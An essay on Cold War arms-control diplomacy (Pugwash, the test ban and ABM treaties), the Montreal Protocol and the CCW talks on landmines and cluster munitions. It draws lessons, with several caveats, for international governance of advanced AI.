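Fallout from hydrogen bomb tests made a test ban popular in the 1950s, but the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to be sure the other would not cheat. Other countries can detect a test in the air by collecting the radioactive debris it scatters. An underground test may produce only a tremor, which seismologists must distinguish from an earthquake.

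In the summer of 1958 the governments gave this problem to a Conference of Experts in Geneva. Most of the delegates were scientists, but the conference was Track 1 because four Western and four Communist governments had appointed them. In seven weeks they agreed on a network of about 170 stations on land and ten on ships. They thought the network, with inspectors visiting the sites of suspicious tremors, could detect underground explosions down to about five kilotons. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union opened treaty talks that October.

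The technical agreement soon broke down. The experts had relied heavily on data from a single American underground test, and new tests that October suggested that explosions were harder to identify than they had assumed. American theorists also calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by setting it off in a large cavity. When the United States presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet delegation suspected it of looking for a way out of the agreement. The talks then stalled over how many times a year foreign inspectors could enter Soviet territory.

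In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conference in London suggested a way to reduce the need for on-site inspections. Each country would host sealed automatic seismic stations, which newspapers called "black boxes", and an international body would examine the recordings. By December, Soviet diplomats had proposed such stations in the official talks. Khrushchev then wrote to Kennedy offering three stations and two or three inspections a year.

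This transfer is unusually easy to trace because the idea of unmanned stations went from a private meeting to a head of government's letter in about three months. A US government panel had already recommended such stations in 1959 as a supplement to the Geneva network. The London Pugwash meeting added the support of Soviet scientists, which made the idea easier for Moscow to propose as its own.

One of the Dartmouth Conferences met during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to U.S.-Soviet Understanding* reports Cousins's recollection that the conference's discussions led to his appointment as an unofficial go-between for Khrushchev, Kennedy and Pope John XXIII. By the spring of 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections, and Khrushchev felt cheated because he believed they had already agreed to about three. Cousins visited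 him in April with Kennedy's assurance that it was an honest misunderstanding. On 1 June Cousins sent the White House a 16-page draft for a speech on peace. According to American University's *Norman Cousins JFK's Historic Peace Speech*, Kennedy's address at the university that month included some of the draft's language.

The governments eventually avoided the verification problem by leaving underground tests out of the ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the three powers signed in August 1963, covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so it needed neither inspections nor black boxes. Washington and London had proposed a partial ban in August 1962, days before the Pugwash meeting in London. Since then, the missile crisis had frightened both the American and Soviet leaders. The Soviet Union was also quarrelling openly with China, and a partial ban let the superpowers'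 weapons laboratories go on testing. Karnofsky notes that people closely involved in the negotiations credited Pugwash directly. Their testimony deserves some weight, but it is better evidence that Pugwash helped build trust and acquaintance than that it shaped the treaty's terms.

### The argument against missile defences

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming warheads. Some American arms control specialists thought such a system could make nuclear war more likely, though many people assumed it was harmless. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and whichever strikes first can destroy 80 per cent of the other's. The victim can still fire 200 missiles at the attacker's cities, which is enough to deter the attack. If each country then builds a defence of its cities that can stop 200 missiles, an attacker can destroy 800 missiles in their silos and intercept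 the rest, so in a crisis each side has a reason to fire first. To restore deterrence, each country would have to double its force to 2,000, so that 400 missiles survive and 200 get through, and this would enlarge the arms race.

The engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against ABM systems at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, but their Soviet colleagues did not accept it. Evangelista and colleagues stress that Soviet participants at first rejected the idea of keeping nuclear weapons for deterrence, and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. Some of this work took place in a smaller Soviet-American study group that the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty organised from 1964. Japanese participants in Pugwash objected to the whole approach because they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, while the case against ABM systems depended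 on both superpowers keeping enough of them to destroy each other.

In June 1967 President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, and had his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explain why both countries should limit ABM systems. Kosygin rejected the argument, saying that defences protected people and that offensive weapons were the ones to limit. The next month Sakharov, who was still a weapons scientist, wrote to the Soviet leadership in favour of the American proposal and asked to publish an article about it, but the leadership refused. After three years of unofficial discussion, the argument had Soviet supporters, but none of them yet decided policy.

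Soviet policy then changed quickly. In June 1968 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that Moscow was willing to discuss limits on missile defences as well as offensive missiles. Formal talks began in November 1969, and within about a year Soviet negotiators were pressing for an agreement on defences alone, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles too. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites, with 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

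*Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a history on the Nobel Prize website, lists limits on missile defences among the issues that Pugwash workshops worked on. Rani Martin's 2022 case study, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, goes further, arguing that Soviet scientists took the American argument home and used it to influence policy makers. Martin's supervisor found the case relatively compelling but pointed out that decisions inside a secretive government are hard to reconstruct fifty years later. Archives help only a little. Evangelista found a 1972 report on fifteen years of Pugwash by Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet group. The report is valuable evidence, but Millionshchikov was asking the authorities to keep supporting the group, so he had every reason to describe it as useful.

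Soviet leaders could also have changed their minds for other reasons, without any help from scientists. McNamara had made the argument to them officially. The ABM system around Moscow was expensive and could not have stopped a large attack. By 1970 the Soviet Union had about as many long-range missiles as the United States, so a freeze no longer meant accepting inferiority. The Americans had also begun to build a defence of their own that might prove better. Still, the scientists had been making the case for three years before Glassboro, in more detail than was possible at a summit, and Soviet officials who came to accept it could consult colleagues who already understood it. Pugwash probably made the change easier and may have made it happen sooner.

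### American instruments in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, citing the difficulty of verification among other reasons. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The agreement bound neither government, though the Academy could not have signed it without Gorbachev's approval. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy and an adviser to Gorbachev, arranged it on the Soviet side.

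In July seismologists from the University of California, San Diego, placed about a dozen devices in the hills near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) called it the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site. The scientists also wanted better estimates of the size of explosions, since a treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons and Washington suspected Moscow of exceeding the limit. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, from its seismic magnitude *m* with a formula of the type

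*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

where *b* is about 0.75 and *a* depends on the rock. The hard, cold rock under Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada. If this raises *a* by 0.3, an analyst who applies the Nevada formula to a Soviet test will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 375. Measurements on the spot could reduce such errors, and in September 1987 the American and Soviet teams set off three large chemical explosions near the site to see how well the stations recorded them.

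The project did not make a Soviet moratorium fully verifiable. On 1 August 1986 a tremor occurred near the other Soviet test site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare. Smith reports in *Geosciences* that regional recordings were not enough to identify the tremor, and that data from distant stations later showed it was an earthquake. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions.

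Gorbachev had announced the moratorium nine months before the NRDC agreement, so the project cannot explain it. But the project did break a Soviet habit of secrecy. For decades Moscow had treated foreign inspection as a cover for spying. In September 1986, two months after the first instruments went in, Soviet diplomats at a conference in Stockholm accepted compulsory on-site inspection of military manoeuvres. In 1988 the two governments measured each other's nuclear tests in an official experiment, and in 1990 they agreed on new verification rules for the 150-kiloton limit. The NRDC may have shown officials what was possible, but the sequence is equally consistent with Gorbachev wanting openness anyway, especially after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, and finding an American environmental group a convenient partner while Reagan was refusing to cooperate.

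### Experts, access and interests

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) gives the best-known theoretical account of how such ideas spread. No government had experienced a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so leaders depended on theories and models to predict what such a war would be like and work out how to prevent it. The models came from an American epistemic community, a network of experts who shared causal beliefs and policy aims and whom governments consulted. Its members included strategists as well as physicists, and several entered government under Kennedy. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union, and Adler called Pugwash a kind of "switchboard" through which the two sides made and kept contact.

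Adler's account fits the ABM case well, since American specialists first made the argument and Soviet negotiators eventually used it. The account explains less about why a government listens to one network of experts and ignores another. Edward Teller, the leading American advocate of the hydrogen bomb, knew as much physics as anyone at Pugwash, and he opposed the test ban.

*The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) uses domestic politics to explain why a transnational community of disarmers had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and strategic defences in the 1980s. A few people at the top of the centralised and secretive Soviet system decided security policy, so a scientist who could reach them did not have to win over a parliament or the press. After 1989 the disarmers could campaign much more freely, but had less success in getting their policies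 carried out. American scientists had long had easier access to officials, senators and journalists than their Soviet colleagues had before 1989, but their opponents had the same access.

Velikhov's role in 1986 illustrates Evangelista's point. Karnofsky's summary gives another example, in which Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists, including Velikhov, had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. Gorbachev was describing his own views, though he may just have been polite to Rotblat. Access to leaders also did not guarantee their agreement, since Sakharov was able to get a letter to the Soviet leadership in 1967 but it changed nothing.

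Sceptics think scholars have paid too much attention to ideas. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complained in *International Security* that there were dozens of elaborate studies of ideas, including Evangelista's, but only a handful of thin accounts of the Soviet Union's material constraints. They argued that economic decline and the rising cost of competing with richer countries explained much of Moscow's retreat from the Cold War. If so, Gorbachev picked advisers who favoured what he already needed to do.

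Leaders' interests explain the timing of all three episodes better than the scientists' ideas do. The proposals were available for months or years before a crisis, a new leader or a change in the military balance gave governments a reason to act on them. Interests are less helpful in explaining what governments agreed to. The Soviet Union could have saved money by cutting its tank armies or its missile programme, so economic pressure alone does not explain why it sought limits on defences in particular. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) reaches a similarly cautious conclusion, that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy and may also have influenced policy directly. Many of the relevant documents remain classified.

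### Nuclear scientists and AI researchers

People who organise scientists' dialogues on AI, or call for a new Pugwash to govern it, often cite this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. It defends the comparison, partly because it is useful to learn which nuclear policies would fail for AI. But several conditions that helped the nuclear scientists are weaker or absent in AI.

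Soviet and American physicists used the same equations, and when they disagreed about how well a seismic network would work, as they did after 1958, they could measure it. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting a more powerful system's abilities or behaviour, and they disagree about how serious the risks are. But agreement on physics did not settle everything. The case against missile defences rested on assumptions about how leaders would behave when frightened, and Soviet scientists who accepted the physics still took years to accept the argument. AI researchers may therefore make more progress by using shared tests and measurements than by waiting for a complete theory.

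States also owned the nuclear weapons, so a Soviet or American leader who accepted a limit could order the laboratories to comply. Private companies develop much of the most advanced AI, and a government that makes a promise abroad also has to impose it on firms at home. Many of the American scientists at Pugwash had university posts and could criticise the weapons programmes without losing their jobs. When a researcher at an AI company argues for limits on the employer's main product, competitors will wonder whose interests the argument serves.

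Verification is also harder for AI. Seismometers abroad can detect a nuclear explosion, but software produces no such signal, and the same system can serve a hospital or an army. Some researchers want to monitor advanced chips as inspectors monitor uranium and plutonium, because chips, unlike software, are physical objects with a traceable supply chain. Checking an AI system may require access to the system itself, whereas the NRDC's seismologists could study Soviet explosions without seeing how the bombs worked. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical work and great trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

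The superpowers had also reached a point where neither could expect to win a nuclear war. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only then. They doubt that the major powers will make a similar bargain on AI until those powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. Governments that still hope to win the competition have less reason to listen when their scientists come home and recommend restraint.

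## The ozone treaty and the part played by industry and technical panels

Private companies made the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so the diplomats who negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1986 and 1987 had to find out which chemicals those companies could stop making and how soon. The treaty's parties, now numbering 198, have tightened it repeatedly, partly under a rule that gives no single government a veto.

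The main ozone-depleting chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents because they don't burn or poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and their chlorine destroys ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer. Within a few years the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had banned CFCs in most sprays.

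### From Vienna to Leesburg

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) started treaty talks in 1982, and *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the agreement, dates the first specific proposal to control CFCs to 1983. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had already banned CFC sprays and wanted everyone else to do the same. The European Community (EC) already had a cap on production capacity, which its companies were not fully using, and wanted others to adopt a cap instead. Because the two sides could not agree, the Vienna Convention of March 1985 only required countries to cooperate on research and exchange information, and set no limits on CFCs.

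Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran UNEP, titled his opening speech in Vienna *Facing a Distant Threat* (1985). Two months after the convention, British scientists reported that about a third or more of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and its cause was still in dispute when the Montreal Protocol was signed.

The delegates in Vienna had also asked UNEP to reopen negotiations, aim for a binding protocol by 1987, and hold a workshop first. Italy hosted the first part of the workshop in Rome in May 1986, according to UNEP (1986), and participants reviewed the production, use and regulation of CFCs. At the second part, in Leesburg, Virginia, in September, they used agreed criteria to compare ways of controlling the chemicals. Governments had ordered the workshop, so it was not Track 2, but people from industry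 and environmental groups took part and nobody had to defend a draft treaty.

UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) is dated 13 October, and two days later UNEP reissued it as a background paper for the official working group. This proves only that the negotiators received the findings. However, the Foreign Service Journal (2010), a magazine for American diplomats, reports that Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, used the Leesburg workshop to help persuade sceptical companies that the threat was real and that they should accept an international agreement.

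Within weeks of the meeting, an alliance of American CFC producers and users endorsed international limits on growth, and DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, supported limits on emissions. The companies had reasons beyond what they heard at Leesburg. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which sent seismologists to Kazakhstan that summer, had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over CFCs, and a settlement required the agency to decide by late 1987 whether to regulate them further. If American firms were going to face limits, they wanted their European competitors to face them too. DuPont also said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

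In early March 1988, six months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts in CFCs. A panel of scientists organised by NASA then reported that ozone was already declining over populated regions, and before the end of the month DuPont promised to phase out CFC production.

### Opening positions and closed meetings

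Formal talks on the protocol began in December 1986. The United States proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent. The EC wanted little more than a cap on production. Britain, France and Italy were protecting large producers, while West Germany and Denmark favoured stronger measures. The few developing countries that attended the early sessions wanted to expand refrigeration and objected to paying for damage that richer countries had caused.

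The two sides also disagreed about trade with countries that stayed outside the treaty. After an early session, the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients* reported that several delegates strongly supported an American article on the subject, while the EC proposed only to study it.

Tolba attended the third session, in Geneva in April 1987, and invited the heads of the main delegations to small closed meetings. They discussed dates and percentages, and Tolba put the results into an informal draft, much as the chairmen had done at the Law of the Sea conference. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* calls this the "breakthrough" session. At the final conference in Montreal that September, the bargaining again took place largely out of sight. In an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), an American trade negotiator recalls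 that Benedick spent most of his time "in the back room" arguing over the size of the cuts and the target year. The trade negotiator meanwhile handled the technical articles with what amounted to a second delegation.

### The first controls

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988), which covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The original text froze consumption of the CFCs at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then lowered the limit to 80 per cent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 per cent from mid-1998. It froze halon consumption from 1992 but required no cuts. Similar limits applied to production, with some extra allowed for supplying developing countries.

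The limits covered the CFCs as a group, weighted by how much ozone each could destroy. A tonne of CFC-11 counted as 1 and a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8, so cutting 100 tonnes of CFC-11 counted the same as cutting 125 tonnes of CFC-113. Each country could therefore start with whichever CFCs were easiest to replace.

The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 40 consumed 70. From 1993, however, countries could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty. If half of those 40 tonnes went to such countries, the exporter's official consumption rose to 90 tonnes, and it had to offset the extra 20 tonnes at home.

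Negotiators added other clauses to win particular governments' support. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay each step by ten years. The Soviet Union could finish factories already in its five-year plan. The treaty would take effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption, so no large user had to accept the limits alone. It entered into force on 1 January 1989.

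### Engineers as judges

A 50 per cent cut would not have been enough to restore the ozone layer. The negotiators expected to revise this target and required the parties to review the controls at least every four years, with advice from expert panels. One panel now assesses the science and another assesses the effects of ultraviolet radiation. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) and its committees examine whether industry can do without the chemicals.

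A TEAP committee takes one group of uses, such as refrigeration or fire protection, and asks which substitutes work, whether they are safe, what they cost and when companies could adopt them. Many of its members are engineers from firms that make or use the chemicals, because few other people know enough to answer these questions. The committees report their findings, and governments decide how to respond. Early committees found that companies could replace CFCs faster than governments had assumed. The Canadian firm Northern Telecom, for example, changed the way it made circuit boards so that they no longer needed cleaning with CFC-113, and saved money.

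One risk is that engineers will protect their employers. Including engineers from competing companies on a committee reduces this risk, since a company selling a substitute has an incentive to contradict a competitor who says that none exists. Such committees work less well when users who do not want to change hold most of the practical knowledge. For example, American strawberry growers kept receiving exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide for about a decade after its 2005 phase-out date, amid disputes over whether the alternatives were good enough.

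### Trade and money

The original protocol banned imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, starting within a year of its entry into force. It also provided for a ban on products containing those chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could avoid these bans by proving that it met the treaty's limits.

These trade measures made staying out of the treaty less attractive. Suppose that cutting CFCs costs a country 2 units, while exporting refrigerators to the treaty's members earns it 3. Without trade measures, the country does better by staying out, since it can keep using CFCs and still export. With them, it would lose the 3 units by staying out, so it does better to join at a cost of 2. The threat also becomes stronger as membership grows, because fewer customers remain outside the treaty. In the seabed negotiations, by contrast, the United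 States expected to keep its navigation rights without joining.

Trade restrictions alone were unlikely to bring in China and India, whose large home markets made them less dependent on exports. Both wanted money to help them switch to substitute chemicals. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that negotiators in London in June 1990 worked behind closed doors on a longer list of chemicals and a fund to help poorer countries buy substitutes. The parties set up the Multilateral Fund at that meeting, and China and India joined the protocol over the next two years.

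The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of switching rather than the whole price of a new factory. Developing and industrial countries have balanced representation on the committee that runs it. The consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which includes changes up to 2018, states that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" effective funding and technology transfer. If these fall short, a developing country can notify the others, and nobody can begin non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties have considered the matter.

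### Tightening without a veto

The adjustment rule in Article 2 lets the parties change the size and timing of cuts for chemicals already on the list. They must first make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, and the decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it. No parliament has to ratify it, and it normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

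Under the 1987 rules, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which protected the large users. The London meeting agreed to replace this consumption test with separate majorities among developing and industrial countries. If 150 developing and 50 industrial countries voted, a proposal would need 134 votes, including at least 76 from developing countries and 26 from industrial ones. The industrial countries could block it on their own only if at least 25 of them voted against it.

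The parties have always managed to adjust the controls by consensus, so they have never used the vote. It probably helped all the same, since a government that knows it can lose has a reason to settle. The limits on the original CFCs changed quickly:

| Meeting | Limits on CFC consumption in industrial countries, as a share of 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% from 1993, 50% from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
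| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), agreed in London on 29 June, were in force by March 1991. Some changes were very small, such as one the parties made in 1995 on the basis of the expert assessments. They changed 3.1 to 2.8 in the formula that capped hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes for CFCs that deplete ozone less, according to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.

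Ronald Reagan's administration accepted this rule, although five years earlier it had rejected the Law of the Sea convention, partly because a majority could have imposed changes to the convention's mining system. The ozone rule was much narrower. A majority could change quantities and dates, but the parties had to amend the treaty to control a new family of chemicals, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. They used this slower procedure for the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

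### The ozone layer in 2026

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, the Ozone Secretariat reported after the parties met in Kigali in November 2026. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. Scientists are due to publish the next full assessment at the end of 2026.

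A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since the early 1990s, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the atmosphere still held the same amount of ozone-depleting chemicals as in 2000.

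The treaty also does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that emissions are far higher. They project that 3.6 per cent of production will escape over the rest of the century, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

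Scientists can catch some violations by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years despite the ban, and stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities tightened enforcement. Large regions still have few stations, and the Kigali meeting could not agree on how to add more. The meeting agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million in unspent money carried over. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that TEAP had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The agreed sum is little more than half of the panel's lowest figure, though the Secretariat calls it adequate.

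### Rival explanations

Benedick attributed much of the success to diplomacy, and AICGS (2011), a research institute on German-American relations, presents his account of the treaty as a model for other environmental talks. The Foreign Service Journal also stresses his work with Congress, industry and campaigners before the negotiations opened. Both sources draw on diplomats' view of their own profession, but several parts of the treaty did depend on negotiators' choices, especially the trade measures, which the EC had only wanted to study.

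*An International Climate Success Story*, from the advocacy group Climate Leadership Council, gives more credit to companies, arguing that their work on substitutes pushed the United States to lead. The timing supports only part of this claim. American industry backed international limits before the talks, which removed a powerful opponent, but DuPont resisted a phase-out until 1988. Cheap substitutes for spray propellants already existed and made the first cuts affordable in Europe, where sprays still used a large share of CFCs. For refrigerators and many solvents, companies developed good alternatives only after the treaty ensured they would have customers. Substitutes therefore explain the rapid tightening of the treaty's limits in the 1990s better than its signing in 1987.

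American self-interest best explains why Washington wanted an agreement at all. The EPA estimated in 1988 that the controls would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long run and bring benefits worth trillions, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It expected the benefits to far exceed the costs even if the United States acted alone. But a weaker treaty with no fund and no adjustment rule would have served the same interest, and it might never have reached a full phase-out. Having few producers made the agreement easier to negotiate and enforce, but didn't in itself give any of them a reason to stop making the chemicals.

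### Ozone and advanced AI

Writers on AI often cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. Governments were already discussing controls on CFCs before scientists discovered the ozone hole, and at first they agreed only to halve consumption. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes a single international body to develop advanced AI, makes the task look easier than it was by describing the discovery of the hole and then a global agreement to phase out CFCs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the treaty's success to clear scientific consensus on the risk, identifiable alternatives, and financial arrangements that dealt with concerns about fairness. That consensus was only partial in 1987, when scientists agreed on the basic chemistry but not on the cause of the hole or the size of future losses. Governments may therefore not need to settle every dispute about AI risk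 before accepting initial limits.

Some of the other conditions do hold for AI. A few companies develop the most capable systems, and they depend on advanced chips that few firms can make. Countries that agreed on limits could refuse to sell those chips to countries that did not, although this would work only if the main chip producers joined. As in the ozone case, companies hold much of the technical knowledge. A panel modelled on TEAP could bring together engineers from competing developers to judge narrow questions, such as whether a particular method of monitoring an AI agent works well enough to require.

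The most serious difference is that advanced AI has no substitute. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, but nobody can offer a government another technology that provides all the economic and military benefits of advanced AI without the danger. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could expect to sell the replacements. A company whose main product is advanced AI would lose far more from a limit on it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that AI develops faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate effects on competition. No country in 1987 expected to gain a lasting military advantage by making more CFCs than its rivals.

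AI is also harder to measure. Negotiators could express the danger of eight ozone-depleting chemicals in weighted tonnes, and scientists could check the totals against measurements of the air. Computing power is the nearest equivalent for AI, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of it, so a fixed limit would weaken over time. An adjustment rule would let governments lower the limit without negotiating a new treaty. The ozone treaty's rule would be too slow, since the parties must receive a proposal six months before they meet, and an agreed change normally takes effect six months after the official notice. A government that expects to lead in AI would also have to let other countries outvote it on a technology it considers vital to its security. The United States accepted that risk for CFCs when it already wanted deeper cuts than most of the countries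 that might have outvoted it.

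## Landmines, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons under a consensus rule

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so they cannot outvote a government that objects, as the parties to the ozone treaty can when one resists faster cuts. Governments adopted the convention in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike, and they have since used it to discuss landmines, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons. On both landmines and cluster munitions, a group of states gave up on the convention and negotiated a ban outside it. In November 2026 the parties failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, and some campaigners now want governments to go outside the convention again.

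### The convention and its rule

The convention contains only general articles. Five protocols set the rules on particular weapons, and each binds only the states that accept it. The parties adopted the original texts by consensus and have kept to that practice. Any government can therefore block the agenda, a negotiating mandate or the negotiated text by objecting to it. Unlike the Law of the Sea delegates, the parties cannot resort to a vote if consensus fails.

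The consensus rule has not always prevented agreement. In 1995 the parties adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them in war. Few governments thought they needed such lasers, and 111 states had accepted the protocol by May 2026. The parties' most recent protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing unexploded weapons after a war and does not ban or limit any weapon.

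### Landmines and the Ottawa process

An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it and can remain dangerous for decades after the soldiers have gone. Six aid and human rights organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. When the CCW's parties began to revise their mine protocol in 1995, the campaign wanted a complete ban, and by the end of the talks about 40 governments supported one.

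Several states with large stocks of old mines, including China and Russia, did not. The amended protocol of May 1996 required mines to be detectable and allowed armies to lay long-lasting ones only in marked and guarded areas. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves, but up to 10 per cent could fail to do so within 30 days. A backup mechanism had to ensure that no more than one in a thousand still worked after 120 days. Governments could postpone some of these requirements for nine years.

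That October, Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria supplied a draft, and governments discussed it at several meetings over the next year.

The organisers avoided a veto by limiting full participation in the final conference, held in Oslo in September 1997, to states that had endorsed a declaration in favour of a landmine ban. Other states could only observe. Delegates could also settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The campaign could attend and speak, which made the process multistakeholder in practice, although only governments could vote. The United States endorsed the declaration shortly before the conference, then asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay and permission to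 keep the small mines that protect its anti-tank mines. It found too little support and withdrew its proposals. The delegates adopted the ban without a vote, and it entered into force in 1999.

### Cluster munitions and the Oslo process

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs. Some fail to explode and then act like mines. Israel fired up to four million of these bombs into southern Lebanon in 2006. At the CCW's review conference that November, a group of states asked to negotiate a new protocol, but others, including the United States, Russia and China, refused. On the last day, Norway announced that it would start talks outside the CCW.

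In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty on cluster munitions by the end of 2008. They and others adopted one in Dublin in May 2008. Its backers made concessions to keep the support of American allies. Members' troops may still take part in operations with a non-member that uses cluster munitions, and the ban exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each able to find its own target.

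The rival process changed what happened inside the CCW. The United States dropped its opposition to CCW talks on cluster munitions in 2007, and that November the parties, including Russia, told their expert group to "negotiate a proposal" on the weapons. By 2011 the group had a draft that banned munitions made before 1980 and allowed most newer ones, some after a transition of up to twelve years. The United States said the draft would have required it to give up more than a third of its stocks. About 50 states, most of them parties to the new ban treaty, blocked the draft because it would have given legal cover to weapons they had outlawed. The consensus rule had protected the stricter treaty, although the weaker text might have removed more weapons from the largest users' arsenals.

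| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Result inside the CCW | Limits on design and placement, 1996 | No protocol, 2006 and 2011 |
| Signatures when the ban opened | 122 states, December 1997 | 94 states, December 2008 |
| Military powers outside the ban | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Stocks that members have destroyed | More than 55 million mines | About 1.5 million munitions, with 179 million submunitions |
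| Withdrawals since 2025 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland | Lithuania |

The record on casualties is less clear. The landmine campaign's yearly survey, *Landmine Monitor*, counted about 25 people a day killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants of war in 1999. The figure fell to about nine a day in 2013, then rose to about 17 in 2024. The survey has become better at finding casualties, which makes the early decline look smaller than it was. Much of the later increase comes from wars in countries such as Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine, and from home-made mines laid by armed groups that do not sign treaties.

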